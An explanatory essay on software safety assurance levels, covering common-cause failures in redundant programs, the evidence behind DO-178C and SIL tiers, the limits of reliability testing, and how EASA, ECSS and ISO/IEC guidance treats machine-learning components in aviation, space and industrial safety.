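Safety analyses often multiply failure probabilities. In an FAA example, two failures together would be catastrophic. One has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present and can stay hidden for more than one flight, as a broken monitor might. The other may then occur at most about once in a million flight hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹, the limit per flight hour for a catastrophe. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and the FAA also expects engineers to look for causes that could produce both.

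Suppose the guidance program and the landing monitor each have a 10⁻⁴ chance of failing in a given hour. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Now suppose that 10% of failures have a shared cause that disables both programs, such as a faulty altimeter that they both read. Reliability engineers can estimate the result with the beta-factor model:

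P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Here p is each program's chance of failing, and β is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. The βp term is the chance of a shared failure, and the squared term is the chance that the programs fail independently at the same time. With p = 10⁻⁴ and β = 0.1, the first is 10⁻⁵ and the second is only about 0.8 × 10⁻⁸.

| Failures with a shared cause | Chance that both fail in an hour | Compared with full independence |
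|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | Same |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 times worse |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | About 100 times worse |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | About 1,000 times worse |

If 10% of failures have a shared cause, adding the monitor makes the system only ten times safer than the guidance program alone. Making each program ten times more reliable would make a coincidental failure of both 100 times less likely, but a failure from a shared cause only ten times less likely. Two programs that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ could reach 10⁻⁹ together only if fewer than about one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause.

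These figures are illustrative and do not correspond to any level. Beland lists improper links between probabilities and levels as one of the problems the new rules were meant to fix.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, from 1986.

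Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

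The 27 versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. If failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the number observed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input that made the second fail. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem might be harder than others, so that different people made mistakes in the same places.

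Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three, about 17 times lower. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for three would have been around 0.000001.

They wrote the reply because Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor and prominent advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students had attacked the experiment. The critics said that the programs were small class projects, that the testing was inadequate and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They cited a six-version UCLA study in which only one identical pair turned up among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

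Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code had caused joint failures. The UCLA team had not published a statistical test of independence. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

A NASA-led follow-up, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also found that failures were not independent, which supports Knight and Leveson. By their account, the study used 20 versions from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, was on the team.

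The replication makes the main finding hard to dismiss, but neither experiment shows how large β would be for professional avionics teams. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested, and their versions were at most about 1,000 lines long. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that cause joint failures. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

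N-version programming is becoming popular again because language models have made extra versions easier to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many programs from one specification. But these versions may not be independent, since AI models can share errors too.

The landing monitor is more likely to be independent than a second guidance program would be, because it solves an easier problem. It doesn't have to find a good path, so it never performs the calculations most likely to make the guidance program fail. It would lose much of that advantage if it read its height from the same altimeter as the guidance program.

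## Does a stricter level produce safer software?

Role-based tiering assumes that software developed to a stricter level is less likely to cause harm. Aviation's accident record fits that assumption, but nobody has published a measurement of how much safety each level adds.

### The accident record

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification, where developers show that software meets its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, in checking whether the requirements covered every hazard, and sometimes in the hazard analysis itself. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern, and *Software is infrastructure* (2025) also attributes them to a breakdown in safety culture.

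Older reviews agree. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, knew of no crash in passenger service that anyone had attributed to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, which covers the previous edition of aviation's software standard, counted over 22,000 certified jets in service and found no aircraft lost on a passenger flight because of software failure.

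Most of the extra work at the higher levels is verification, so this is good evidence for doing that work. If the verification were inadequate, some of those jets would probably have crashed because a program did not meet its requirements.

The record also shows that the method is weak when engineers overlook a hazard. The hazard analysis determines a component's level and many of its requirements, so a missed hazard can lead to both too low a level and a faulty specification. Raising the level afterwards would only partly help, because the developers would mostly be checking more thoroughly that the program matched the faulty specification.

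Other safeguards deserve some of the credit. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 and whose pilot received warnings that it was both flying too fast and about to stall. An accelerometer had failed, and because of a software flaw, the unit that used it lost its record of the failure after a restart. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and eventually landed safely, so the flight does not count as a software accident. Daniels takes this as a sign that aviation may have relied less on automation than people suppose.

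Rushby suggests further reasons for the good record. Investigators study every accident and publish what they learn. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly, so there is time to update the standard. A few experienced companies write most of the software, and they tend to follow the intent of the standard as well as its wording. An industry that copied the levels without these conditions might not get the same results.

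### Do the levels differ from each other?

Daniels found no public data on the defect rate of level A software, or on any difference between the levels. The closest evidence comes from Andy German, who used static analysis on software for the Lockheed C-130J transport aircraft and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because level A had only one more objective than level B under the standard of the time, and an anomaly in the code is not necessarily dangerous. Comparing levels C and D would be more informative, since the workload changes most between them. Daniels proposed an experiment along these lines, in which one team would verify an open-source program to level D and another would take the same program to C, then B, then A. Counting the defects found at each stage would show how many more defects the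 extra effort uncovers.

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests an easier start. Researchers could ask certifiers to imagine 100 programs that had met a given group of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of the kind of flaw those objectives target. They could then compare the estimates with the service history of real programs, though the paper acknowledges weaknesses in both sources.

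### Accidents in which no component fails

Nancy Leveson, co-author of the N-version programming experiment, argues that safety is a property of the whole system and that accidents can happen when every component works as specified. In a column that egdaylight quotes, she writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." A proof that a program is correct can show only that two formal models are consistent, and no complete model of a complex physical system exists.

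In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off a wet runway in Warsaw, killing two people. To prevent accidental use in flight, the software allowed reverse thrust and the wing panels that help slow an aircraft only after it detected a landing. The aircraft touched down on one side first, and the software kept both disabled until the other side touched down. Daniels cites the accident as a case where software faithfully implemented requirements that were unsafe in unforeseen circumstances.

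Defenders can reply that aviation already starts from the whole aircraft and covers functions that act when they should not. Rushby thinks these failures are often more serious than functions that stop. The strictest tasks can also improve the requirements, because developers must write MC/DC tests from the requirements, and those tests must exercise the branches in the code. The requirements therefore need to be about as detailed as the code. Good requirements would also be of little use if the software did not follow them.

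These are good reasons to keep the rigour, but they don't answer most of Leveson's objection. More detailed requirements would not have helped at Warsaw unless someone had thought of a landing like that one.

### Following the process is not reaching the target

Industrial plants and railways use safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The international standard IEC 61508 gives each SIL a range of dangerous failure rates. For equipment that operates continuously, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 4 means between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The standard also recommends development methods for each level.

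Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, warns against concluding that a system has reached a SIL just because its developers followed that level's process. Someone still has to assess the evidence the process produces, and for software that evidence usually can't show that the failure rate is low enough.

Redmill also objects to suppliers who advertise a "SIL 3 pump" or any other component with a level of its own. Safety depends on the application, so a component that was suitable in one system may be dangerous in another that requires the same SIL. A SIL also doesn't identify which qualities matter. An air traffic control system once crashed during a routine test after a momentary loss of power and took about an hour to restart. A level based on how rarely the system fails would be a poor measure of how quickly it recovers.

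Bishop (2005) put numbers on the gap between process and result. Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, examined a 200,000-line program that its developers had written with a SIL 1 process. An estimated one or two dangerous faults remained when the final 1,060 hours of testing began. Bishop's theory gives a worst-case failure rate:

λ ≤ N / (eT)

Here N is the number of dangerous faults left, T is the hours of testing and e is about 2.718. One remaining fault gives a worst case of one dangerous failure every 2,880 hours, and two faults give a worst case of one every 1,440 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures.

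The program then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so the worst case was probably pessimistic. But even Bishop's most optimistic estimate, 14,000 hours, was far short of SIL 1. The system still met its actual safety needs because other safeguards limited the effects of dangerous failures. Bishop thought that the same process might reach SIL 1 on a program of 10,000 lines, which would contain fewer faults. A set of methods therefore can't guarantee a failure rate without a limit on program size.

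One reply is that these are misuses of SILs. A 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, states that safety functions have SILs and "pure software does not have a SIL." Redmill also wants to keep SILs, and considers them useful for setting targets and choosing methods. Misuse explains the "SIL 3 pump", but not Bishop's example, where the developers used the recommended process and still missed the numerical target.

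### Is there any reason to expect fewer failures?

The National Research Council made a broader criticism, finding that certification schemes had a mixed record and that some were largely ineffective or even counterproductive. It called claims of extraordinary dependability "unsubstantiated" when they were based on following a particular process. It wanted developers to start instead with explicit claims about what a system would do and under what conditions.

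Rushby agrees that standards should explain how their evidence supports safety, but defends them because they draw on past experience and set a solid minimum. A safety case, which is a written argument that a particular system is safe, can be much worse than a standard. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. The National Research Council did not propose abandoning process requirements either, since developers need rigorous processes to preserve the chain of evidence behind their claims.

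Rushby also discusses an explanation of how more checking could lead to fewer failures, which he credits to Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. Checking gives no direct measure of how often a program fails, but it can make it more likely that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The chance of failure is then:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

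Suppose imperfect programs fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. If level C work left a 10% chance that a program was imperfect and level A work left a 1% chance, the average rates of dangerous failure would be 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. These figures are invented, but they show how a stricter level could reduce risk even though nobody could measure the failure rate of any single program.

A good record on past projects gives much less confidence than SIL 4 requires. By Bishop's calculation, after 10,000 hours of testing, the chance of a dangerous fault must be below about 27% for SIL 1 and 0.03% for SIL 4. If someone starts with no opinion about a method and sees it succeed n times out of n, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) puts the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Reaching the SIL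 4 figure would take more than 3,000 successes in a row on comparable projects.

A small chance that a safety claim is wrong can also dominate the total risk. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³. If a back-up guaranteed that even the bad models were no worse than 10⁻⁴, the risk would fall to about 10⁻⁵. Confidence would then grow further as the model accumulated safe flights.

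There is a plausible explanation of how stricter levels reduce failures, and the accident record fits it, but there is no good evidence that level A software fails less often than once in a billion hours.

### Why testing can't replace rigour at the top

If nobody can show what the process achieves, testing the finished software might seem a better approach. It works well for modest targets. Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To show with 99% confidence that the rate is below r, testers need a failure-free run so long that a program failing at rate r would have had only a 1% chance of achieving it:

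e^(−rT) = 0.01, so T = ln(100)/r ≈ 4.6/r

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | One copy under test | 1,000 copies in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,600 hours, or about 6 months | 4.6 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | About 53 years | 19 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | About 5,300 years | 5.3 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | About 525,000 years | 525 years |

These times assume no failures. One failure raises the required time to about 6.6/r, and if the developers fix the fault, they have a new program and arguably have to start again.

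Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered whether testers could save time by watching a program improve as developers removed its bugs. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, reaching the failure rate that flight control needs would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

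Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. For someone with no prior opinion about a program, 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, that person would need to see a billion first, or have strong independent reasons to trust the program, which rigorous development is meant to supply.

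Computers have become much faster since 1993, so testers can now simulate far more hours of operation. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then become the main ones, such as whether the test equipment works and can detect a wrong answer. They also object to people citing their work to defend aviation's standard, since the fact that nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ by testing doesn't mean that following the standard achieves it.

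Railway signalling has come closest to accumulating enough hours in service. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, counted about 710 million equipment hours for SIL 4 systems without an accident caused by an unsafe failure. By the formula above, that supports an accident rate below about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. But SIL 4 limits unsafe failures, most of which cause no accident, perhaps because no other train is nearby. In Britain, about one in 500 potentially dangerous incidents in which a train passed a stop signal led to an accident.

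Short therefore assumed 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. With a somewhat more lenient estimate of the accident rate, this gave 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour, which is the range for SIL 2. The calculation assumed one accident when there had been none, and it left out a lot of equipment. Including Short's guesses for that equipment lowered the figure to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of SIL 4. After more than 30 years of service, the published data can't show whether the strictest level meets its target.

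### Components that can only be tested

Engineers can often strengthen the evidence from tests by inspecting a program's design and code. They have much less to inspect in a large learned model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that verification of machine learning "is forced to rely on testing," because current formal methods do not scale to large neural networks. Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing a system only from the outside gives very low confidence.

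For a component like this, the amount of realistic testing limits how low a failure rate anyone can credibly claim. Testing may be enough for the airline's maintenance-note drafter. To show that it omits a defect in fewer than one note in 1,000, people would have to check about 4,600 representative notes and find no omissions. Comparable evidence for the elevator controller would require half a million years of testing without a failure.

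The tests also have to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Testing the drafter on notes about light aircraft would therefore provide little evidence of how often it leaves out defects on airliners.

Adding a monitor could lower the reliability that a learned controller has to demonstrate in testing. If 46,000 hours of testing showed that the controller failed less than once in 10,000 hours, a monitor that missed no more than one in 100,000 of those failures would bring the combined rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing the monitor to that standard would take about 460,000 realistic controller failures without a miss, and these would be hard to produce when nobody fully knows how the model can fail.

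## How do standards and regulators place machine learning on the scale?

Engineers can give a learned model a level like any other component, because the level depends on what would happen if the component failed. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes three jobs for a neural network that finds and reads airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera. If the network only shows the signs to pilots who are also watching for them, a failure is minor and the network gets level D. If it can trigger a warning or apply the brakes when the aircraft is about to pass a holding-position sign without permission, it gets level C. If it helps to steer an aircraft that taxis by itself, it gets level B or A, depending on the category of aircraft.

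The difficulty comes later, when developers have to do the work the level requires. Much of that work is designed for software in which a programmer wrote each piece of code to meet a requirement, but a neural network's parameters are set by training. Regulators have mostly responded by keeping learned models out of the highest levels and asking for new kinds of evidence at the lower ones.

### Why a neural network can meet level D

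In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through DO-178C, aviation's software standard, objective by objective. They concluded that a neural network could meet every objective that applies at level D, as long as its developers finish training it before it enters service.

The argument depends on the network's place in the development process. Developers normally write high-level requirements, which describe what the program should do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. Dmitriev and colleagues keep the high-level requirements as ordinary text and treat the trained network as the low-level requirements. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can turn it into code directly.

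This choice matters because developers have to trace low-level requirements to the code, and show that their tests cover them, at level C and above but not at level D. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can say which weights carry out which requirement.

Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise would not help much either. A network runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so almost any test exercises all of its code. The researchers cite an experiment in which a single random input achieved 100% coverage. MC/DC can expose a mistaken "or" in ordinary code, but in a network the equivalent mistake would be in the weights, not in the code that multiplies them.

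The study achieved its aim of showing that the existing standard allows a level D network to be certified. This was possible largely because level D requires developers to show little about a program's design. How often such a network misreads a sign still depends on the performance requirements its developers write and the tests they choose. Later work has concentrated on making certification cheaper. For example, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) adapts an existing scoring scheme for machine-learning tests to level D.

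### Evidence about data instead of code

Above level D, developers need a substitute for the trace from requirement to code. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has one it calls "learning assurance". Developers take planned, systematic steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, until they can show with enough confidence that the model meets its requirements, works on data it has not seen and tolerates disturbances.

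*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a short explanation of why tracing fails, from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. With machine learning, "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out the process that the project developed. Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and verification going up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. For the runway sign reader, the steps would be roughly these:

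1. Engineers write the requirements, including the conditions in which the network has to work.
2. They collect and label separate sets of images for training the network, comparing candidates and running the final test.
3. They decide how to measure performance, which designs to try and how to choose between them.
4. They train and compare candidates until they have a single model.
5. They run that model on the test images, study where it fails and pass the results to the safety assessment.
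6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there.
7. They carry out an independent check that the team used the data correctly throughout and that the data match the requirements.

The test images lose much of their value if the team tries many models on them and keeps the best one, because part of its score will be luck. Converting the model can also invalidate earlier evidence. If engineers round the weights to save memory, for instance, the converted network may give different answers from the one they tested.

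The evidence has to show that the data cover the operational design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into boxes and checking the data in each. The runway sign project specified three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each of distance, camera height and sideways offset. These make 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 boxes, and a team could reasonably collect images for all of them. Five more conditions with four values each would make it 1,327,104. The method also can't reveal a gap in a condition that nobody listed, such as snow stuck to the sign.

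Developers then have to show that the model generalizes, meaning that it performs about as well on new data as it did in testing. EASA asks for generalization bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse it could do. One simple bound for the error rate is:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of test images, and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 images and δ = 1%, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points. A hundred times as many images would cut it only to 0.15 points. A perfect test score allows a tighter bound, but 10,000 images without a mistake would still only bound the error rate at about one in 2,200. These figures assume that the test images are a random sample of what the camera will see in service, which simulator images are not.

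The last property is robustness, which means that a sign reader should not change its answer because of a raindrop on the lens or a little glare. EASA accepts that developers may not be able to meet all of its objectives for a model that nobody fully understands, and expects them to address the remaining risk.

A common industry standard for this work is late. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies that write many of aviation's technical standards, began developing it in 2019 as ED-324 and ARP6983. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), the standard was still a draft in October 2026, with a target publication date of 31 December. The FAA has also examined the W-shaped process, in a research report with Daedalean on a landing system that uses a neural network.

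### Consequence and authority on separate scales

A learned component in European aviation gets both the usual assurance level, which is based on the consequences of failure, and an AI level, which describes how people and the system share authority. EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, defines AI Levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also includes a Level 0.

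| AI level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Have no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what a person can perceive | Make every decision and take every action |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | Make every decision and take every action |
| 2A | Acts to help a person reach that person's goal | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
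| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal | Oversee it and can override it at any time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts on them | Monitor it from a distance and can step in |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts on them | Take no part |

The two ratings often rise together, but not always. The sign reader that only informs pilots would probably be at Level 1A, and the one that steers the aircraft at Level 3. A learned program that adjusted the cabin lights by itself would be at Level 3B even if its failure had no effect on safety. One that only displayed airspeed would be at Level 1A, even though a wrong value on both pilots' screens could contribute to a crash.

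The US military combines severity and control in one index, while EASA rates them separately and uses both ratings to decide which objectives apply. EASA's approach seems better suited to AI because different programs need different work. A lighting program needs little assurance of any kind, whereas an airspeed display needs strong evidence about the model and a way for pilots to notice when it is wrong.

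EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" isn't enough by itself, and it applies the same thinking to AI tools that organisations use on the ground. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The airline's maintenance-note drafter could therefore go without qualification if the engineer checks every draft against the original log entry. If the engineer only reads the drafts for plausibility, the airline would have to qualify the drafter, because that doesn't count as verification.

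### The limits in EASA's 2024 guidance

Issue 02 limits how critical a learned component may be. EASA will initially accept models trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only up to level C, and models trained by unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data, only at level D. EASA says this is because there is little operating experience and no settled way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives, such as generalization bounds for unsupervised learning, at the highest levels.

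EASA also says, perhaps more importantly, that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents." A constituent is a bounded group of hardware or software containing at least one learned model and the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and outputs.

Read strictly, this sentence means that a learned model must keep the level that its worst effect implies, whatever surrounds it. A learned guidance program for landing in fog would then need level A, which EASA does not accept for learned models, and adding a monitor would not make it certifiable. On a narrower reading, developers may not divide a level among the parts inside the constituent, but a separate monitor could still lower the whole constituent to level C. Pairing a complex program with a simple monitor could therefore open critical functions to machine learning in Europe only under the narrower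 reading. EASA plans to revisit the limit as it gains experience.

For the level C version of the runway sign reader, Dmitriev and colleagues ran two neural networks side by side and gave each level D, which the usual allocation rules allow for a major failure condition. The networks had different architectures. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor passed on the first network's answer only if the second reported the same sign in roughly the same place. EASA's limit would rule out this arrangement on the strict reading, and also on the narrow reading if both networks were in one constituent.

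The monitor applies a loose test for whether the networks place the sign in roughly the same location. Each network draws a box around the sign, and the monitor divides the area of overlap by the total area the boxes cover. It accepts any result of at least 0.32, so two boxes of equal size can pass with slightly less than half of each overlapping the other. The researchers chose that threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. When the networks disagree, the monitor marks the output as invalid, and the crew gets no help with a sign that may be hard to read. Losing that help is acceptable only if the pilots are still watching for signs themselves.

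*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional aviation processes up to level C for selected applications. It also cites a literature review that found no single method sufficient at every level. EASA's ceiling for supervised learning is therefore about the same as the highest level reached in published demonstrations.

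### What the newer proposals would change

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into regulation. It published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA based this work on Issue 02, according to its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

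The proposal keeps the main features of the 2024 guidance. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it classifies systems by their authority, then adjusts the assurance requirements according to each system's effect on safety. It also limits the criticality of AI systems at first and forbids safety-related systems from learning during operation. Developers may retrain a model offline and install the new version through a documented change.

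The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that regulators should certify AI to the same standard as any other aviation system, and that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. If regulators applied that test literally, it would exclude most neural networks even at level C. EASA accepts some opacity and limits the harm it can cause. The association's position is stronger at levels A and B, where no amount of practical testing can make up for not understanding the program.

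In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, describes two changes that directly affect levels. The first would let developers use off-the-shelf models, including large language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful evaluation of their performance. The second would allow a one-level reduction for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall.

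The draft's reduction for a "net safety benefit" would be new. Until now, a component could get a lower level only if the design contained its failures. Under the draft, it could get one for preventing accidents, even if its own failures remained as harmful as before. A special EASA board would decide each case. According to the blog, the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no component could go below a fixed minimum.

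There is a good argument for this. The sign reader that brakes automatically might prevent several collisions for each time it brakes without cause. Traditional certification counts only the unwanted braking, so it could keep the system off aircraft that would be safer with it. But the benefit is an average over many flights, and a lower level doesn't make the harmful failures rarer. Estimating the benefit would also leave more room for disagreement than rating a failure, and the applicant would have a strong incentive to overestimate it.

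One level can also make a large difference for a neural network. Going from C to D would remove the objectives for low-level requirements, which a network can't meet in the ordinary way. Going from B to C would bring a supervised model under the 2024 ceiling, if the final version keeps that ceiling. EASA could reduce the danger by requiring evidence from actual operations of the benefit. The draft already allows "shadow operations," in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data.

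### Space projects draw the line one category higher

The *Machine learning handbook* (2024) from ECSS, the European space standards body, covers software in criticality categories B, C and D, but not A. The existing ECSS quality requirements suit deterministic programs, and ECSS acknowledges that projects cannot use them to verify machine learning for critical applications. The handbook instead offers guidelines for selecting and checking data and for training and testing models. It is not a finished standard, and in November 2024 ECSS still left each project to define its own.

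A ceiling of category B is higher than EASA's, because category B includes software whose failure could lose an entire mission. The main extra requirement for category A is full MC/DC, which reveals little about a neural network. Excluding category A is therefore better understood as a judgement about consequences, since category A covers software whose failure could kill someone if nothing else is in place to prevent the death.

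Space projects can also allow more use of machine learning because a satellite operator can usually accept the loss of an uncrewed spacecraft as a financial risk, while an airline can't treat its passengers' lives that way. Most current uses are on the ground, such as analysing satellite images, although ECSS expects AI to become more valuable in flight.

ECSS recommends running a learned model inside a "safety cage." Its handbook distinguishes warning states from catastrophic ones, and its example architecture runs several processes in parallel. The cage resembles the Simplex design, in which a simple controller takes over before a complex one can do harm. Because ECSS allows a one-step reduction, the cage could also move a learned program from category A to B, where the handbook applies.

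### Keeping AI out of the safety function

Factories, chemical plants and similar sites often rely on a dedicated safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, to stop a dangerous process. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on using AI in and around such functions. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains the report's two classifications and applies them to an example.

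The first classification has six usage levels, from A1 to D, based on the AI's relation to the safety function. At A1, the AI makes automated decisions within the safety system. At D, it is outside the safety function and separate enough to have no effect on it. These letters are easy to confuse with aviation's, which refer to the severity of a failure.

The second classification sorts the technology by whether engineers can develop and review it with existing safety standards. They can do so fully for Class I, only partly for Class II, and not at all for Class III. In principle, engineers can use the two classifications together to judge whether known methods are enough. At usage level D, the technology matters much less, because the conventional safety function does not depend on the AI.

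Flehmig and colleagues designed a system for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks into an enclosed space, several small neural networks estimate the leak rate from early sensor readings. A second model then predicts where the gas will spread and how certain the prediction is, so operators can act early. A separate, conventional shutdown system closes the valves when hydrogen reaches about 4% in air, the concentration at which it can burn. Because of this shutdown system, the researchers place the AI at usage level D.

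In tests, the forecast had an average error of about 2.5 percentage points of hydrogen concentration, more than half of the 4% limit. It performed worst on large leaks, where accuracy matters most. The data contained few such leaks, so the networks badly underestimated them and the forecast came out too low. The researchers used 32 leak scenarios in an open-ended channel rather than a ship, and they present the work as a proof of concept.

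They argue that the AI adds no risk to the shutdown system, which works whatever the forecast shows. They also propose checks that flag unusual inputs, and advise operators to act cautiously when the model is uncertain. This supports level D as far as the shutdown system's own reliability goes. But a misleading forecast could still make an accident more likely by changing how often that system has to work:

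accidents per year = leaks per year × share that operators fail to stop × chance that the shutdown fails

Suppose there are ten serious leaks a year, and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 attempts. If operators stop nine of the ten leaks themselves, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If a reassuring forecast leads them to stop only five, an accident happens about once in 200 years, even though the shutdown system is just as reliable. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that an AI component can affect safety even when it is separate from the safety function. The AI and the shutdown system also read the same sensors in this design, so a faulty sensor could mislead both.

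ISO and IEC are working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to succeed the report. It was still a committee draft when the hydrogen paper appeared in October 2026.

### Should a safeguard lower the class at all?

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. It classifies a system as high-consequence if the harm it could cause is severe or irreversible, however many controls surround it. Controls can lower only the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once there is evidence that they work. The hydrogen forecaster would probably be high-consequence, because engineers would have to classify it without taking the shutdown system into account.

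ECSS also ignores back-ups at first but then lets the software's category drop, a step that Srivastava leaves out. One advantage of leaving it out is that the class doesn't depend on a claim of independence that may turn out to be wrong. If someone later removes or weakens the monitor, the system is still in the right class, whereas an aviation team would have to work out the levels again.

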